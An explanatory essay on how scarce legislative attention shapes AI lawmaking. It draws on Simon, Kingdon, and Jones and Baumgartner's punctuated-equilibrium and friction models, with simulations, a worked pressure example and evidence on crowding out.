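# Legislative attention as a limit on AI lawmaking

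## What does it mean to say that legislative attention is scarce?

Legislative attention is the time and effort that members, committees, staff and leaders can give to a subject. It is scarce because far more subjects compete for it than a legislature can take up at once. The subjects a legislature is seriously working on at a given time make up its agenda. A proposed rule on artificial intelligence, such as a duty on developers to test their models before release, has to find a place on that agenda beside the annual budget, wars, nominations and older laws that are about to expire. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a Brookings Institution report (Signé, 2026), describes the same difficulty for governments at the local, national and global level, which face far more problems than they have the attention and resources to address.

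The idea that attention is scarce goes back to Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. In a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length, Simon began with a neighbor's pair of rabbits. The rabbits multiplied, and a world full of rabbits is short of lettuce because they eat it. Information similarly uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." Readers bear most of the cost, and Simon suggested that friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the hours they spent reading it.

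*The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner 2005) applies the idea that attention is scarce to the US government. Interest groups, agencies, think tanks, academics and Congress's own research offices send members of Congress more information than they can read. Economists usually treat information as a good that people must search and pay for, but members of Congress mostly have to winnow it, which means deciding which problems can wait. On this view, another report on the risks of AI does little for a legislator who hasn't had time to read the existing ones.

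### What can run out

"Attention" covers several different resources, and a legislature can have plenty of one while it runs short of another.

- Floor time is the time in which the full chamber debates and votes. Each chamber has one floor, and nobody can open a second one to clear a backlog.
- Committee time goes on hearings and on markups, the meetings at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Many committees can meet on the same morning, although members often sit on more than one and cannot be in two rooms.
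- Staff expertise means having somebody on the payroll who knows enough about how companies train and test AI models to tell a workable requirement from an unworkable one. Simon's essay contains a useful test here: a new unit lightens the load on the rest of an organization only if it takes in more information than it gives out. An aide who reads forty submissions and writes two pages passes. An aide who forwards all forty with a cover note does not.
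- Leaders' priorities are the few subjects on which a speaker, a majority leader or a prime minister will spend personal effort. Baumgartner makes this point in lecture slides: division of labor lets a government do many things at once, but the prime minister's time stays scarce, and so does space on the front page.
- Drafting capacity is the labor of the lawyers who turn an idea into text that fits the existing statute book. For a subject new to the law, even the definitions are slow work.

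All of these amounts can change over time. Jones and Baumgartner found that the overall capacity of the US government's agenda rose and then fell in the decades after the Second World War, rather than simply growing with the population and the economy. They link the fall to conservative arguments that government had become too large. Calling attention scarce therefore describes the limits at a given moment. Over a few years a legislature can hire more staff or drafters, but it has much less room to add floor time.

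### One bill, from subcommittee to floor

Simon also distinguished parallel from serial processing of information, and the difference explains why the floor matters so much. Parallel processing splits work among specialized units that all run at once, so the Postal Service delivers the mail whatever the Energy Department is doing. Serial processing takes things one at a time, as a person must when a decision needs full concentration.

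Suppose a member of the US House of Representatives wants developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to report serious safety failures to a federal agency. Lawyers draft the bill, the member introduces it, and a subcommittee holds a hearing with company engineers and academics as witnesses. At the same time, another subcommittee takes evidence on crop insurance and a third questions admirals about shipyards. The AI bill barely slows the other two subcommittees. This parallel processing is the main reason legislatures have committees.

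The chair of the full committee receives bills from several subcommittees and has a limited number of markup days, so the AI bill may wait behind one the chair cares about more. If the committee approves the bill, it goes to the House with a written report. It then needs time on the floor, where the House takes up one bill at a time. Party leaders decide the order, weighing the AI bill against everything the other committees have finished. If the House passes the bill, it has to wait again in the Senate.

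Suppose twenty committees each finish two bills a week and the floor has time to debate eight. Of the forty bills, thirty-two have to wait. Doubling the committees' staff might produce eighty bills a week, but the floor would still debate only eight. Extra committee capacity mostly lengthens the line unless the chamber agrees to pass more of the committees' work without much debate.

Chambers defer to their committees on bills that hardly anyone opposes. Jones and Baumgartner point out that deferring gets around the limit on the chamber's attention, but they describe the limit as "Circumvented, but not avoided." A controversial bill needs open debate, or representative government loses its meaning. Even routine votes take time. The chamber also has to monitor its committees, and specialized committees are poorly suited to problems that cut across them. That mismatch seems likely to be serious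 for AI, since one bill can touch consumer protection, copyright, military procurement and criminal law.

Jones and Baumgartner argue that a warning strong enough to prompt action when a legislature has few other issues on its agenda can fail to do so when the agenda is crowded. If they are right, the seriousness of an AI problem is not enough to predict when a legislature will act on it.

### Streams and windows

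The best-known account of how a subject reaches the government's agenda is by the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* describes three largely independent "streams" in government. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should address. In the policy stream, specialists develop and debate proposals, often for years and before anyone in power is interested. The politics stream includes elections, shifts in public mood and pressure from organized groups. Occasionally a recognized problem, a ready proposal and favorable politics coincide for a short period, called a policy window. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in a survey of research on the framework, stress that these windows are often fleeting. They are short because attention is limited. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that attention often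 shifts abruptly to a new problem before anyone can design a solution to the old one from scratch, so most windows close unused and advocates do better to have a proposal ready. A disaster does not guarantee a window either. Signé cites work by Birkland showing that the effect of a crisis depends on how clear its causes are and whether organized groups are ready to use it.

Kingdon mainly explained how subjects reach the agenda, which is different from how they become law. Later scholars, whom Signé reviews, therefore divided the policy window into two. In the agenda window, a proposal becomes linked to a problem. In the decision window, supporters have to bargain to overcome vetoes and the balance of party seats, so an AI bill can get through the first window and still fail in the second.

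### Talk, hearings, bills and laws

Much confusion about AI lawmaking comes from treating four measures as one: how much legislators talk about AI, how many hearings they hold on it, how many AI bills they introduce, and how many they enact. These activities take different resources and need the consent of different numbers of people.

Talk takes little effort, since a member can post about AI or give a speech without asking anyone, but it does carry some information about priorities. Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff that compared public discussion of AI on social media with the attention policymakers gave it. Policymakers' attention followed public discussion of the economic side of AI but not of its ethics, even though policymakers' own interest in AI ethics was growing.

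A hearing takes more, since it needs a committee slot and a chair willing to give it, but it need not involve a bill. In *Evaluating Congress's information processing capacity*, an article on LegBranch, a website about Congress, the political scientists Jonathan Lewallen, Sean Theriault and Bryan Jones describe sorting about 22,000 congressional hearings by whether they examined a problem, checked how an existing policy was working, or considered a proposed solution. A count of AI hearings that ignores purpose will therefore overstate how near Congress is to legislating. The researchers also recorded whether every witness took the same position. On average, 69 percent of hearings were "exploratory", meaning that the committee heard a range of opinion or neutral analysis. The share was around 55 percent for commerce and at least 75 percent for defense. AI comes up under both headings, so two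 committees that each hold one AI hearing can learn very different amounts.

Introducing a bill takes only a sponsor and some drafting. Kingdon regarded many bills as part of a long "softening up," in a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*. Specialists float ideas, members introduce bills and make speeches, and drafters amend the text in response to the reaction and float it again, with nobody expecting a law that year. If a thousand AI bills die in committee, they may have failed, or they may be part of a fairly ordinary stage for a new subject, in which many sponsors never expected their bills to pass.

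Enactment takes the most time and effort of the four. A US federal law normally needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, and it uses floor time and leaders' effort that the other three can do without. Jones and Baumgartner kept the measures separate for this reason. They compared the problems that Americans named as most important in Gallup polls with the hearings Congress held and the statutes it passed over roughly fifty years, weighting the statutes by importance. Hearings followed public concern closely, but statutes followed it much more loosely. In their account, a hearing is comparatively easy to get, while a satisfactory policy is hard to get.

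### Lack of time or lack of agreement

A competing and more familiar explanation for that gap between hearings and statutes is that bills fail because legislators disagree about them. On AI, they may disagree about whether to regulate at all, who should be liable for harm, or whether federal law should override state law (preemption). If disagreement is what stops AI bills, more floor time would lead to more debate without getting them passed.

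Some scholars think disagreement explains less of Congress's inaction than is usually assumed. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2020) attribute Congress's failure to renew government programs on time to a shortage of capacity to process information, rooted in the committee system, rather than to partisan division. *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* (2013) similarly criticizes research on Congress for a bias toward conflict that leaves agreement understudied. Both are useful correctives, but renewals favor the capacity view because Congress has already agreed to those programs at least once, which is not true of most AI proposals.

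The attention theorists accept that disagreement matters too. Jones and Baumgartner count limited attention, the need for supermajorities, and the need for cooperation between separate institutions among the obstacles that hold up action. Signé lists limited bandwidth and political disagreement as separate barriers.

In practice, scarce attention and disagreement are hard to separate. *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* (Lewallen, 2024) studied the "serial shift", when Congress moves from handling many issues in committee to one at a time. Lewallen measured disagreement in committee by counting the separate opinions that members attach to committee reports. Issues with more conflict at the decision stage also drew more of these opinions. Committee chairs may be turning to contentious subjects they had been avoiding, or they may be provoking conflict by breaking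 committee norms. The relationship is short-lived, and because both things happen in the same period, it cannot show which caused the other. It is firmest in three areas, including science and technology. Pushing an AI bill toward a decision could therefore plausibly bring out disagreement that was invisible while the bill sat in a subcommittee.

Contested bills also take more time, because they need longer debate and more of the leaders' effort. Leaders count votes before they schedule a bill. If a bill never reaches the floor, they may have given its place to more urgent business or kept it off because they expected it to lose, and outsiders can't tell which happened.

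Better evidence comes from what happens when a bill does get time. If both parties accept a text that sits for months and then passes within days of a slot opening, the obstacle was probably time. If negotiators return to a bill repeatedly and it still lacks votes, the obstacle was probably disagreement. Extra staff and committee days could help the first bill but would do little for the second, except by giving its negotiators longer to find a compromise. In that case, the two explanations become hard to distinguish.

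## How does limited attention produce long inaction and then sudden lawmaking?

A lack of time or agreement can delay a bill, but neither explains why the wait so often ends in a large law rather than a modest one. The best-known explanation is punctuated equilibrium, the theory that policy stays nearly still for long periods and then changes abruptly when attention shifts. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set it out in their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They took the name from evolutionary biology, where it describes species that hardly change for a very long time and then produce new species comparatively fast.

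### Specialists, newcomers and feedback

The theory builds on the distinction between parallel and serial processing. Congress leaves most subjects to small communities of committee members, agency officials and interest groups. When one interest dominates such a community, Baumgartner and Jones call it a policy monopoly. Its members control who takes part and benefit from a "policy image", a simple and usually favorable public idea of what the policy is for.

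Most of the time, negative feedback keeps policy in place by counteracting change, as a thermostat adds heat when a room cools. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones use regulation as an example. If an official favors business too heavily, consumer groups back a challenger at the next election, and the official moves back toward the middle. With positive feedback, each change makes the next one more likely. For example, politicians talk about prescription drug coverage because voters seem worried, and voters worry more because politicians keep talking about it.

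Nuclear power went through both phases. Baumgartner and Jones (1991) recall in *The Politics of Disequilibrium* that Americans in 1955 expected atomic electricity to be "too cheap to meter." While that image held, specialists ran nuclear policy with little interference. Two decades later, after billions of dollars had been spent, the public thought the technology was dangerous, new participants demanded a say, and the specialists' monopoly on policy began to collapse.

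US crime policy changed faster. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, describe a modest federal role before the late 1960s. Then press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it rose together, while riots broke out in many cities. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterwards the three measures stopped moving together, and specialists again handled the issue. The researchers do not single out one of the three as the cause, because each reinforced the others.

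American institutions contribute to both long inaction and sudden lawmaking. Separate chambers, overlapping committees and fifty state governments give opponents many places to stop a proposal. Once a subject attracts wide attention, newcomers can use many of these same bodies to act on it.

This early version of the theory does not fit AI well, because a subject so new may not have an established monopoly to overturn. Jones and Baumgartner's later work does not require a monopoly. They treat a legislature as a body that receives signals about problems and turns them into policy, and they examine how the size of the response relates to the size of the signal.

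### Why steady adjustment would produce a bell curve

Under incrementalism, the dominant view of policy change from the late 1950s, each year's policy is last year's plus a small adjustment. In symbols, P(t) = P(t−1) + e(t), where P is the policy, such as a program's budget, and e is the adjustment. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner worked out how a large collection of such changes would be distributed. If each adjustment is the sum of many independent influences, some pushing up and others down, they mostly cancel. By the central limit theorem, if the influences have roughly equal weight, their sum comes close to a normal distribution, the bell curve, even if none of them is normally distributed.

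A simulation tested whether a few influences would be enough to produce a normal distribution. It added together five variables, each made up of 10,000 random numbers distorted by a different nonlinear function. The sum was almost exactly normal, with a kurtosis of 2.94.

Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's variation comes from extreme cases. It is the average fourth power of the observations' distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. The fourth power gives a few extreme cases a lot of weight. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Statisticians call a distribution with a higher kurtosis "leptokurtic". Compared with a bell curve of the same spread, it has a taller central peak, thinner shoulders and fatter tails. A leptokurtic distribution of policy changes therefore has many tiny changes, few moderate ones, and more huge ones than a bell curve would predict.

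Jones and Baumgartner then repeated the five-variable exercise with a weight of 0.8 on one variable and 0.05 on each of the other four. Kurtosis rose to 5.65. The inputs had the same shapes as before, so the fat tails came entirely from overreliance on a single indicator.

Their political example is the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Well before the photographs appeared in 2004, the Red Cross had reported abuses, and relatives of the military police had written to members of Congress. Legislators discounted these warnings until the photographs came out, then discussed little else for days. They also focused more on that one prison than on general interrogation policy.

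### Three ways to answer a signal

Institutions add further obstacles, which Jones and Baumgartner sort into four kinds of cost. Information costs come from finding out what one needs to know. Cognitive costs arise when nobody has noticed that a decision is needed. Decision costs come from the bargaining and vetoes on the way to an agreement, and transaction costs come from carrying it out, including enacting a statute that everyone already supports. Together these costs make up friction, which a signal must overcome before an institution acts on it. The effect on policy depends on how friction enters the relationship between signal and policy change. Let S be the strength of the signal, R the resulting change in policy, and b a constant that converts S into R.

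- With no costs, the response is proportionate: R = bS. If b is 1, signals of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 produce responses of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3.
- With a fixed cost C, the response is R = bS − C. If C is 1, the same four signals produce 0, 0, 1 and 2. The legislature ignores weak signals and answers strong ones at a constant discount.
- With costs that interact with the signal, the response is R = b × S × C. Here C is a multiplier that depends on the signal. It is small for weak signals, because opponents and procedure absorb them. It is large for strong ones, because politicians who would normally resist join the bandwagon. For their simulations, Jones and Baumgartner used R = bS³, which amounts to setting the multiplier at S². The four signals now produce 0.125, 1, 8 and 27.

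A fixed cost is enough to produce long inaction and occasional large change, without any bandwagon. If signals follow a normal distribution and the fixed cost is one standard deviation in either direction, about two-thirds of signals produce no response, and the kurtosis of the responses is roughly 12. Jones and Baumgartner understated this effect because they thought a fixed cost would make little difference if the response stayed proportionate above the threshold.

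The interacting costs produce far more extreme results. Jones and Baumgartner drew 10,000 signals from a normal distribution, cubed them to represent cognitive costs, then cubed the results to represent institutional costs. Kurtosis rose from 3.0 to 36.3 and then to 977. When they started from a uniform distribution, in which all values within a range are equally likely, it rose from 1.79 to 3.70 and then to 9.73.

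The kurtosis of 977 is best read as "extremely large," because the theoretical value for a normal variable cubed twice is about 187,000 and a sample of 10,000 cannot show a kurtosis above 10,000. Jones and Baumgartner acknowledge that the cube is an arbitrary choice. They tried other curves for the cognitive stage, and most gave fat tails too. The exception was the square root, which represents people who react quickly to a small signal and then lose interest. It lowered kurtosis to 2.5, but cubing those results to add the institutional stage raised it to 7.5.

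### Budgets and statutes since 1947

The main evidence from real government comes from US budget authority, the legal permission to spend that Congress grants each year. Jones, Baumgartner and their collaborators calculated the annual percentage change in inflation-adjusted budget authority for sixty categories of federal programs from fiscal year 1947 to 2003, then plotted all the changes in a single histogram. The typical program grew by about 4 percent a year. No bell curve fits the histogram, which has a tall, narrow peak of small changes, few moderate increases or cuts, and a long tail that reaches past increases of 100 percent.

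In their book, Jones and Baumgartner extended the analysis to more than 400,000 observations of elections, the stock market, news coverage, bills, hearings, executive orders and statutes. They hypothesized that kurtosis would rise with friction. Average kurtosis was 6.37 for elections, markets and news coverage, where few people can block a change. It was almost 23 for measures of the policy process, from bill introductions to statutes, and over 72 for budgets.

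The averages fit the hypothesis better than the individual series do. Statutes had lower kurtosis than hearings, although passing a statute is harder than holding a hearing, and the kurtosis of executive orders was closer to that of elections than to that of other policy series. Jones and Baumgartner call kurtosis a "finicky" statistic, so they also measured how slowly the tails of each distribution thin out. By that measure, statutes had the most extreme changes of any series except budgets, as the hypothesis requires. It is a little uncomfortable that the result for statutes, which matter most for AI rules, depends on the choice of statistic.

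The budget pattern looks solid. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public* tested whether quirks in the US data had created the fat tails, and found that removing the potentially misleading series made only small differences. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009) reports the same pattern of mostly tiny changes with occasional large ones in many Western democracies. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that friction increases at later stages of policymaking in Belgium, Denmark and the United States.

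### Pressure that builds between sessions

In the cubing exercise, each signal gets a response and disappears. Real problems that legislators ignore tend to come back, so Jones and Baumgartner worked with the political scientist James Stimson to build a simulation in which unanswered signals accumulate.

In each period the program draws a signal at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and adds whatever earlier periods left unanswered. If the total exceeds a threshold, C, the legislature responds in full. Otherwise it responds to only a fraction, λ (lambda), and the rest carries over. Setting λ to 0 produces gridlock, with no response below the threshold, while setting it to 1 removes all friction. A third setting, β (beta), amplifies or shrinks the response.

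Jones and Baumgartner ran the simulation for a million periods per run. With λ at 1, meaning no friction, kurtosis was 3 whatever the threshold C. With any appreciable friction the tails were fat, and kurtosis climbed steeply as C rose or λ fell. One run with C = 3, λ = 0.4 and β = 1 had a kurtosis of 371, and its histogram closely resembles that of the budget data. The real budgets had a still taller peak and fatter tails, and they think the difference comes from bandwagons and cognitive costs, which the simulation leaves out.

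As an invented example, suppose a legislature has a threshold of C = 3 and no amplification (β = 1). Reports of AI failures, expert warnings and constituents' complaints produce combined signals of 0.8, 1.1, 0.4 and 1.2 in four successive sessions. Pressure in each session is the new signal plus whatever the last session left unanswered.

| Session | New signal | Pressure (λ = 0) | Response (λ = 0) | Pressure (λ = 0.5) | Response (λ = 0.5) |
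|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.78 | 0.89 |

With λ = 0, the legislature does nothing for three sessions and then passes a law of size 3.5. The signal in session four is barely stronger than the one in session two, which led to no law at the time. About two-thirds of the law's size is a response to signals from earlier sessions, although someone looking for its cause would naturally study session four.

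With λ = 0.5, the legislature passes a small measure every session. Pressure never rises above 1.78, so it never reaches the threshold for a big law. The four measures add up to 2.61, leaving 0.89 of the pressure unanswered at the end.

That second outcome assumes each small measure deals with half of everything outstanding. If it deals with only half of the new signal and none of the old backlog, the backlog grows to 1.75 by the end of session four. With further signals of average size, pressure would cross the threshold in session six. Jones and Baumgartner's description of the model fits either assumption. The difference matters for AI because a reporting duty could reduce the backlog by uncovering dangerous models and getting them fixed, or it could merely satisfy this year's critics and delay a burst of lawmaking.

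Pressure can also fall without a law passing, because signals in the simulation can be negative. If session three had brought reassuring news worth −1.0, pressure would have dropped to 0.9 and reached only 2.1 in session four. Jones and Baumgartner call this the situation "blowing over."

Social Security in the 1940s is a historical example of pressure for change building up before Congress acts. Congress made major amendments in 1939 but only two very minor adjustments over the next decade, even though Presidents Roosevelt and Truman called for expansion, advisory commissions recommended it, and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. In 1950 Congress raised old-age and survivors' benefits by 77 percent and covered many more people. Spending rose 25 percent in the next fiscal year and 37 percent in the year after that. The episode is a poor guide to the effect of limited time, though,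 because some of the delay came from disagreement. Attention did shift away for part of the decade, but Republicans also argued against expansion on the merits.

There is some evidence that smaller, earlier responses prevent larger, later ones. A 2006 review by Baumgartner and colleagues cites research by Berkman and Reenock on US state governments, where gradual administrative changes could remove the need for a sweeping reorganization. It also cites work by Robinson on Texas school districts, where the more bureaucratic districts adjusted their spending better to their finances, presumably because they had more people gathering and processing information. Neither case is very close to AI lawmaking, but both suggest that governments can change λ.

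### What this would mean for AI rules

If friction works this way for AI, there should be years of hearings and reports but few statutes. That record would be of little help in predicting whether a major law is coming, because a session can end without an AI statute whether pressure for one remains or concern has faded.

The resulting law would probably also be out of proportion to the incident that triggered it. A moderately serious incident after years of ignored warnings could produce a sweeping statute, while a worse incident in an earlier year could have produced nothing. Advocates and companies who judge political risk by the severity of the latest incident would overestimate it at some times and underestimate it at others.

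In the model, a sudden law can have three separate faults, which the word "overreaction" tends to blur. It can be late, as in the illustration, where the response of 3.5 equals the sum of the four signals and is large only compared with the latest one. It can be excessive, as it would be if β were 1.5 and the legislature answered a total signal of 3.5 with a response of 5.25. A bandwagon could also produce an excessive response. Finally, a law can be badly aimed, because legislators who respond to one vivid indicator write rules about that indicator. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager to commit suicide, Congress might pass strict rules for companion apps and do nothing about the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. After a cyberattack, the gaps might be reversed. More floor time in earlier sessions could help with lateness, but it would do little about bad aim unless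 somebody used the time to look at the other indicators.

*Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 article skeptical of technology regulation, sums up the history of new technologies as "We marvel, then we fear, then we regulate." It draws on the sociologist Stanley Cohen's theory of moral panics and lists novels, comic books, film, radio, cable and video games as examples. It gives two further reasons to expect badly fitted law. Large incumbents have concentrated interests in the details and will shape the rules meant to restrain them, and legislators lack the local knowledge that good rules require, especially in a field that moves as fast as AI.

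The point about knowledge is strong, and it applies especially to a bill that legislators draft in a few weeks under public pressure. The historical list is weaker evidence because it covers entertainment and media, where the fears mostly look exaggerated in hindsight, and leaves out technologies where the warnings were sound. Someone who accepts the friction model could also draw the opposite lesson from the same history, that legislators should act earlier and in smaller steps to avoid writing the whole law during a panic.

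Mistakes in laws passed in a rush would probably last. Jones and Baumgartner found that policy expansions come in bigger jumps than cutbacks, perhaps because the groups that benefit from a program can defend it. The agencies and procedures that a burst of lawmaking creates also tend to remain after the public loses interest.

State laws could soften the pattern. Jones and Baumgartner expect federalism to reduce kurtosis because it weakens the coalitions that can veto change. In the simulation's terms, a state AI law is a partial response that relieves some pressure while Congress is occupied elsewhere. Preempting state AI laws without a federal rule to replace them would lower λ, and the model then implies a longer wait followed by a larger federal law. In practice, state laws could also have the opposite effect, because companies that face many conflicting state rules may press Congress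 for a single national standard, which adds to the federal signal.

### Other sources of fat tails

The weak point in inferring friction from fat tails is the assumption that the signals follow a bell curve. *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* argues that the usual assumptions guarantee normal inputs only if the variance of the signals stays constant over time, and shows that the variance of one major public opinion question changed. Suppose a legislature responds in perfect proportion to signals whose standard deviation is 1 in half of all years and 3 in the other half. The kurtosis of its policy changes would be about 4.9, even with no friction.

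The objection is especially strong for AI, because the technology itself may advance in bursts. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) applies the same biological term to AI performance, describing periods of stable benchmarks interrupted by concentrated advances. If frontier AI develops like that, the signals that reach lawmakers will also come in bursts, and a sudden AI law could be a timely and proportionate response to a sudden change. Jones and Baumgartner reply that government as a whole receives many different signals, which should average out to something close to a normal distribution. That is a reasonable defense of the budget findings, but it helps much less with a single subject like AI, where a handful of companies produce most of the news.

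Kurtosis rises at later stages of policymaking, and uneven signals do not easily explain this, since hearings, statutes and budgets presumably respond to the same world. This rise is the best evidence for friction, though the comparison is rough. The researchers sorted hearings and statutes into nineteen broad topics but budgets into sixty program categories, which may account for some of the difference in kurtosis.

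Jones and Baumgartner discuss two internal causes besides friction. The first is a cascade, in which people copy each other instead of judging the problem for themselves, as investors do in a market bubble, so a small event can lead to a very large reaction. The second is the "sieve," which comes from John Padgett's work on budgeting around 1980. An official goes through the options in order, starting close to the status quo, and takes the first one that passes every test, such as merit and the current fiscal climate. The harder the tests, the further the official has to go from the status quo. Jones and Baumgartner suspect that cascades, sieves and friction all operate together.

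Friction, as Jones and Baumgartner use the term, includes both lack of time and lack of agreement. They count floor time for a bill that everyone supports as a transaction cost, and bargaining as a decision cost. They judge that decision costs generally outweigh transaction costs in the American system, but they combine the two in one term. Theories with no role for attention can also produce sudden change. In Keith Krehbiel's account of "pivotal politics," which they cite, policy stays the same while the legislators whose votes are decisive prefer the status quo, and it changes suddenly once elections have moved those pivotal members far enough. An AI law passed after ten years of inaction would fit that theory as well as it fits one based on attention.

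Elections, markets and news coverage give a rough idea of the effect of limited attention alone, because formal barriers to change are low there. Jones and Baumgartner attribute most of the remaining kurtosis in these areas to limits on what people notice and process. That kurtosis averaged 6.37, compared with 3 for a bell curve and 72 for budgets. On that reading, limited attention by itself makes change somewhat uneven, and change becomes extremely uneven only where many separate people have to approve a decision.

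Change may also be less sudden than the word "punctuation" suggests. Segal and Baumgartner found that almost 65 percent of budget changes belong to series lasting four years or more, and that about a fifth of the growing series produced 80 percent of all the increases. They consider this consistent with the theory. So a punctuation in AI lawmaking could be a series of connected statutes passed over several years, and the first might look unimpressive when it passes.

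The most serious limitation, which Baumgartner and colleagues concede, is that nobody can predict when a punctuation will come or how it will turn out. Accurate predictions are possible only for the system as a whole. Seismologists similarly know roughly how many large earthquakes to expect for every thousand small ones, but not the year of the next large one. Because nobody can observe C, λ or the accumulated pressure for AI in advance, the threshold can be used to explain any law after it passes but not to predict when one will pass.

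A single subject such as AI cannot confirm the theory, because several other explanations also predict a long delay followed by a big law. It could still provide evidence against the theory if Congress passed moderate AI laws at a steady pace, each roughly in proportion to events since the last. Friction on this subject would then be much lower than Jones and Baumgartner's evidence suggests.

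## Does attention to one issue really take it away from another?

Much of the argument that scarce attention delays AI rules depends on crowding out, which happens when one subject loses attention because another has taken it. Crowding out is obvious over a single afternoon, since a chamber debating a war can't also debate AI. It is much less obvious over a year or two, because a legislature can sit for longer, hire more staff or put several subjects into one bill. An AI bill dropped in the month a war begins may also have failed because its sponsors already lacked the votes. Good evidence of crowding out therefore has to show that the neglected subject would have received attention without the competing one.

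### War, the economy and everything else

The broadest evidence covers presidents and prime ministers rather than legislatures. *Effects of the Core Functions of Government* (Jennings, Bevan and colleagues, 2011) examines the annual speeches, such as the State of the Union address, in which the executives of Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States set out their plans. The data for most countries begin in the 1940s or 1950s. Coders sorted about 50,000 statements into 19 topics, and the researchers calculated how widely attention was spread across those topics in each speech.

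Their measure is entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is a topic's share of the speech, ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over all the topics. A speech about a single topic scores 0. A speech that gives all 19 topics equal space scores 2.94, the maximum. Suppose there are only seven topics, and a speech gives half its statements to the economy, a quarter to defense and 5 percent to each of the other five. The speech scores 1.44. If the economy and defense swap places, the score is still 1.44. If the economy's share falls by 25 points and each small topic's share rises by 5, the score rises to 1.84. A falling score therefore means the agenda has narrowed.

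Jennings and colleagues expected five "core" topics to narrow the agenda because no government can neglect them: the economy, defense, international affairs, government operations, and law and order. They called all other topics "selective" because governments can choose whether to address them. Across 310 annual observations, they estimated how entropy changed with each topic's share, controlling for the previous year's entropy, the length of the speech, the party in power and the country. Four of the five core topics narrowed the agenda, with coefficients of −1.04 for international affairs, −0.57 for the economy, −0.51 for defense and −0.50 for government operations. A speech that devoted half its statements to international affairs would score about 0.52 lower than one that ignored them, a large drop given that country averages range from 1.8 to 2.4. Law and order had a weak effect in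 the opposite direction, broadening the agenda.

Most selective topics had positive coefficients, and the largest, 3.95, was for space, science, technology and communications, the category that would hold most AI policy. Jennings and colleagues conclude that core issues push out selective ones but not each other, and that selective issues get attention when core concerns ease. If so, an AI rule presented as technology policy would be among the subjects most easily pushed out, while the same rule presented as part of national defense might help push out other issues.

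This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because entropy would behave in much the same way without any special competition between core and selective issues. Suppose a growing topic takes space from all the others in proportion to their size. The effect on entropy is then ln((1 − p)/p) − H′, where p is the topic's share of the speech and H′ is the entropy of the rest of the speech taken by itself. If H′ is 2.2, which is fairly typical, a topic that already fills a quarter of the speech has an effect of −1.1, close to the estimate for international affairs. A topic that fills 1 percent has an effect of +2.4. The effect changes sign when the topic fills about a tenth of the speech. The mix of negative and positive coefficients may therefore mostly reflect differences in topic size. Jennings and colleagues reject the idea that size alone explains their result, but a direct test would compare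 what happens to the shares of technology, health and the economy when a war begins.

The defense result also depends on one country. Without the US speeches, its coefficient turns positive and is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

An issue can also get less attention in speeches without getting less in lawmaking. Bevan and Jennings (2012), in *Representation, Agendas and Institutions*, compared speeches, laws and budgets in the United States and the United Kingdom from 1951 to 2003. Speeches followed the public's priorities more closely than laws and budgets, which face more institutional friction. Breunig, Grossman and Schnatterer, in *Connecting Government Announcements and Public Policy*, observe that scholars often assume a close link between what governments announce and what they enact, although only a few studies of individual countries have tested this. If a president drops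 AI from the annual address, AI has lost some of the president's attention, but a subcommittee can continue its hearings on it.

### Airtime and hearings

Crowding out is hard to prove mainly because whatever pushes a subject off the agenda may also change how much the subject matters. A recession, for example, takes up a legislature's time and also makes new regulation look less attractive. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) avoids this problem by using events that compete for attention but are unrelated to the need for relief.

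In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre, and the US television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm. About a year earlier, in a quieter news period, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people and also affected 40,000. Two days later the US ambassador declared that storm a disaster, which released American aid. The ambassador made no declaration for the 1999 storm.

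Eisensee and Strömberg then examined 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. About a tenth appeared on the networks' evening news, and about a fifth received relief from the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance. They measured rival news by whether the Olympic Games were on and by "news pressure," the number of minutes a typical broadcast spent on its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. An extra 2.4 minutes of news pressure (two standard deviations) lowered the chance of coverage by 4 percentage points and the chance of relief by 3. On average, a disaster during the Olympics was 5 points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief.

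From these figures they estimated that a news story raised the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points for borderline disasters, the ones that reach the news only when little else is happening. The standard error was large, at 25 points. Across all disasters the average effect was probably no more than 16 points, because some disasters receive aid regardless of coverage and many small ones never do. If AI incidents work like this, crowding out matters most for moderately serious problems, since a catastrophe would get legislators' attention regardless of other news.

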